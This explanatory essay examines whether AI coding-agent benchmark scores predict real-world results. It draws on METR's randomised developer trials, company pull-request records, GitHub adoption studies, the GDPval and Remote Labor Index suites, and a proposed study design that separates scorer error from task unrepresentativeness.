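Suite scores can be far higher than success rates in real use and still predict them well. Suppose three agents score 50%, 60% and 70% on a suite, and customers accept 20%, 25% and 30% of their work. Each ten-point increase on the suite corresponds to a five-point increase in the acceptance rate, so a company could use the scores to choose an agent or estimate the benefit of an upgrade. If customers instead accepted 25%, 20% and 26%, the scores would be of little help.

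To find out whether suite scores predict results in real use, researchers need a score and a measured outcome for each of several agents. Most studies of real use have measured what happens when people get AI tools. These studies can show whether high scores came with large gains, but not how closely gains follow scores.

### METR's randomised trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that METR ran with 16 developers. They worked on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for an average of five years. The developers listed real issues they wanted to resolve and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each of the 246 issues to allow or forbid AI tools. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with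 Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They recorded how long each issue took, including time spent on changes that a reviewer requested.

In a trial, developers took 19% longer to complete issues when they could use AI, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had forecast a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts 38%. The 19% figure comes from a regression that adjusts for how long developers expected each issue to take. The raw averages differ by 34%, partly because the issues in the AI group happened to be slightly harder.

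Developers defined the issues before they were randomly assigned, so they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting the work into smaller pieces. However, the outcome is how long a person takes with AI available, not how often an agent succeeds alone. Developers were also free not to use AI, and in the labelled screen recordings they didn't use it on 16% of the issues where it was allowed.

The slowdown is surprising because METR had estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about an hour, and many issues in the trial took about that long. METR investigated this in its August 2025 study, whose 18 issues came from two of the trial's projects. For issues of their average length, 1.3 hours, a one-hour horizon and β = 1 imply a success rate of

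$$\frac{1}{1+1.3}\approx43\%$$

The agent's actual pass rate of 38%, though imprecise, gives no sign that these issues were much harder than METR's suite tasks of similar length. The large gap appeared only when METR reviewed the 15 patches and found none ready to merge. This suggests that the scorer contributed more to the gap than the tasks did. But METR chose issues with good tests, and such issues may be clearer than typical ones, so the comparison could miss some of the error from unrepresentative tasks.

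METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of the 15 patches mergeable. The developers had needed about 78 minutes to resolve an issue themselves. Using this agent would therefore save time only if instructing it, waiting for it and finding the faults in its patch took less than about 36 minutes in total.

Becker and colleagues found evidence that five features of the trial contributed to the slowdown, including the developers' familiarity with the code, the size of the projects and the unreliability of the tools. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The team warned against applying the result to small new projects, unfamiliar code or later models.

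### When developers refuse to work without AI

METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the original developers took an estimated 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the data an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI.

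METR is mainly concerned that the trial missed the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. More developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without it. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others. One developer completed none of the tasks they had to do without AI.

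When developers withhold tasks from a study, they create a coverage problem like those in task suites. If AI saves 60% of the time on a fifth of a developer's tasks and nothing on the rest, it saves 12% overall when the tasks are equally long. If the developer withholds that fifth, the study would show no time saved. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates for this reason.

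Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken. They could work on something else while an agent was running, so the time from start to finish no longer measured their effort.

Asking people how much they gain avoids these problems but introduces others. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked separately how AI changed the speed and the value of their work. A researcher might use AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of days, even though the dashboard matters little to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, while the median estimates of the increase in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question.

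METR doubts the size of these estimates. It examined all seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. Two had public work that METR could inspect, and METR was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR recruited respondents through contacts, directories and social media, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied, so the respondents may also be unusually enthusiastic about AI.

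### From code to software that people use

Company records cover far more work than a trial can. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests each active developer opened per month rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. Merged pull requests per engineer, the company's own measure, rose by a factor of 2.31.

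Much of this rise may have had other causes. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, adjusting for company-wide changes in the same month. They mainly estimate a 1.46-fold increase at the level of AI use in April 2026. Developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact size of its effect is uncertain.

Developers could meet a target for pull requests by splitting their work into smaller ones, but He and colleagues found no sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the numbers of new features and bug fixes both rose. A count of pull requests still does not show whether customers wanted the features, and it omits design work and mentoring.

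By 2026, a merge had also become weaker evidence that a colleague had examined the code and found it good. During the study, the share of pull requests with a human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with human comments fell from 39% to 21%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but this measure misses working code that is hard to maintain.

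Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further towards its users. They combined public GitHub activity with records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers, and compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. These are the estimated effects of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer and agents that work on their own:

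| Outcome | Activity relative to no adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180% increase in commits came with a 30% increase in releases. A release is closer to a finished product than a commit, but its contents can range from a typo fix to a year's work. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps had generally risen but their total use in the first three months after launch had not. The new apps may be poor, or good apps may need longer to find users, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out most software that companies write for their own use.

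Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage needs both the output of the previous stage and human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. If x is the amount of code, h is human effort and both have equal weight, output with this elasticity is

$$y=\left(\tfrac12x^{-3}+\tfrac12h^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

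Starting from x = h = 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%. An unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26%, because people still have to review and release the code. The equal weights are an illustration, but the example shows how an agent could be excellent at writing code and still have little effect on finished software.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar pattern in work records from 718 firms. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, the firms produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests after adopting agents, but the rate at which they completed planned tasks and features did not change significantly. The average time from submitting a pull request to merging it rose by 49%.

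Overloaded reviewers could explain the longer wait, but not why the share of pull requests needing changes nearly doubled. Chen and Stratton's model therefore allows AI to affect the quality of code as well as its quantity. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds of revision for pull requests that their company attributed to AI, so quality may differ between firms.

Maintainers of open-source projects, who also receive code from strangers, report a heavier burden. In a survey described by Carter (2026) in *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era*, 64% of maintainers of large projects said AI-assisted contributions had lengthened reviews. According to the survey, about 25% of incoming pull requests across all projects were low-quality AI submissions.

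### Research at AI companies

Research is a demanding test because much of the work has no ready-made scorer. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes a METR review of internal data at Anthropic. METR estimated that by October 2026, the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

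Anthropic's benchmark index gives an acceleration of 1.9 times, but it can't independently confirm that suite scores predict research progress, because it also measures that progress by benchmark scores. METR warns that the index measures tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR treats as very weak evidence. Anthropic also removed from the public report most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, so outsiders can't easily check the conclusion.

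METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that measured more directly how much a model helps people work. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

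Every participant had an AI model, so nobody had to agree to work without one. Repeating the experiment with several models would show whether the ones with higher suite scores help researchers more. But the pilot covers only one task with an easily measured result, so it can't show whether the same advantage would appear when researchers have to choose a question or interpret an ambiguous result.

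### Two suites of paid work

Suites based on paid work are meant to be closer to real use, but their scores can differ widely. When OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, appeared in autumn 2025, the best agents scored just under 50% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. Scores on both have risen since, but they can't be compared directly because the suites are designed differently.

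Experienced professionals wrote GDPval's tasks based on their own work, and the tasks take people about seven hours on average. Other professionals compare the agent's result with a human one without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the agent wins or ties. The Remote Labor Index uses projects that freelancers had already completed, in about 29 hours on average. Graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

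The two suites also involve different skills. Many GDPval tasks require documents, spreadsheets or slides, while the Remote Labor Index includes a lot of 3D design, video and architecture. The gap in scores could therefore come from the kind of work, its length or the standard of grading. Grading the same results under both standards would isolate the effect of the grading standard. Neither score directly measures how an agent would do in a continuing job, because in both suites the agent receives a complete brief and submits its work once.

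### Other reasons for a gap

A disappointing result in real use doesn't prove that a suite is invalid, because the result depends on people's decisions as well as on the agent's ability. If an agent doubles the supply of good patches but the number of reviewers stays the same, the patches may wait longer for review. The company would then release little more software, even if the agent's score were accurate.

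The study and the suite may also have tested different models. The slowdown measured with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 is not evidence of whether a 2026 model's score is accurate. Demirer and colleagues found that productivity gains grew around major model launches, which suggests that better models help more. However, He and colleagues could not separate the effects of three Claude releases from the general rise in AI use. They found an equally large effect for a made-up release in August 2025, a month with no actual release.

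Learning to use a new tool takes time, too. In He and colleagues' study, a developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and had roughly doubled after nine months. A short trial would have captured little of that gain. But developers who benefit most may also use AI most, so learning may not explain all of the later increase. Becker and colleagues saw no clear improvement over developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, so inexperience is a less convincing explanation for the slowdown they measured.

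Finally, users may need a higher success rate than the 50% behind most published time horizons. With β = 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon reaches 90% success only on tasks that take people about 13 minutes, since

$$\frac{1}{1+t/120}=0.9\quad\Rightarrow\quad t=\frac{120}{9}\approx13\text{ minutes}$$

A company that needs 90% reliability would find the agent unsuitable for hour-long tasks, as the curve predicts. The company's mistake would be misreading the horizon. METR itself gives several reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. For example, most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

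### A study that could separate the explanations

METR's study of the 18 open-source issues, with its two kinds of grading, comes closest to the study that would settle most of these questions. But it tested only one model, included only issues that had tests, and relied on METR's staff as reviewers instead of the projects' maintainers. Maintainers did the reviewing in METR's later study, but the tasks came from SWE-bench Verified.

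A fuller study would draw a random sample of requests from a company's queue before anyone had started on them. The agent would attempt each one alone, with the files and tools an employee would have. Someone who had not seen the agent's work would write tests like those in the suite, and the person who made the request would decide whether to use the result. The evaluator would also run the same agent on the suite, with the same scaffold and budget, and have experts grade those runs by the users' standard.

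With the numbers from the worked example, the study would produce four success rates:

| | Suite's scorer | Users' standard |
|---|---|---|
| Suite tasks | 62.5% | 50% |
| Company's requests | 46% | 25% |

The difference between the columns is the scorer's error on each set of tasks. The difference between the rows under the users' standard comes from the tasks. With 200 requests, the 25% and the 21-point scoring error would each have a margin of error of about 6 points, which is small enough to show that both the scorer and the tasks are at fault.

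Programs won't be able to test the results of some requests. Dropping these requests would reproduce the bias towards checkable work, so users should grade the results and the evaluator should report them separately. Mixing in employees' work without identifying it would also help, because users may reject some of that too.

To measure the effect of people working with the agent, the evaluator could take more requests from the queue and randomly assign them to employees working with or without it. Using the queue would stop employees from holding back the tasks on which they most want AI, although some employees might still refuse to take part. The evaluator should measure the total working time until the user accepts the result, including review and repairs. Screen recordings, which Becker and colleagues used, could help estimate how much time an employee spends on each task when several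 agents are running.

If the company ran older and newer agents on the same saved requests, it could distinguish progress in the models from employees' growing experience. It would also get the several pairs of suite scores and outcomes it needs to test whether the scores predict the outcomes. The agents should range from weak to strong, because a suite may rank very different agents correctly and still fail to rank the best ones. The company would have to keep the requests private so that later models don't learn the answers in training.

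Users can also change their minds about work they have accepted. A patch may cause trouble when a colleague next edits the code, and a financial model may turn out to be wrong at the end of the quarter. The evaluator should ask again after a few months whether the work is still in use and how much time people have spent correcting it.
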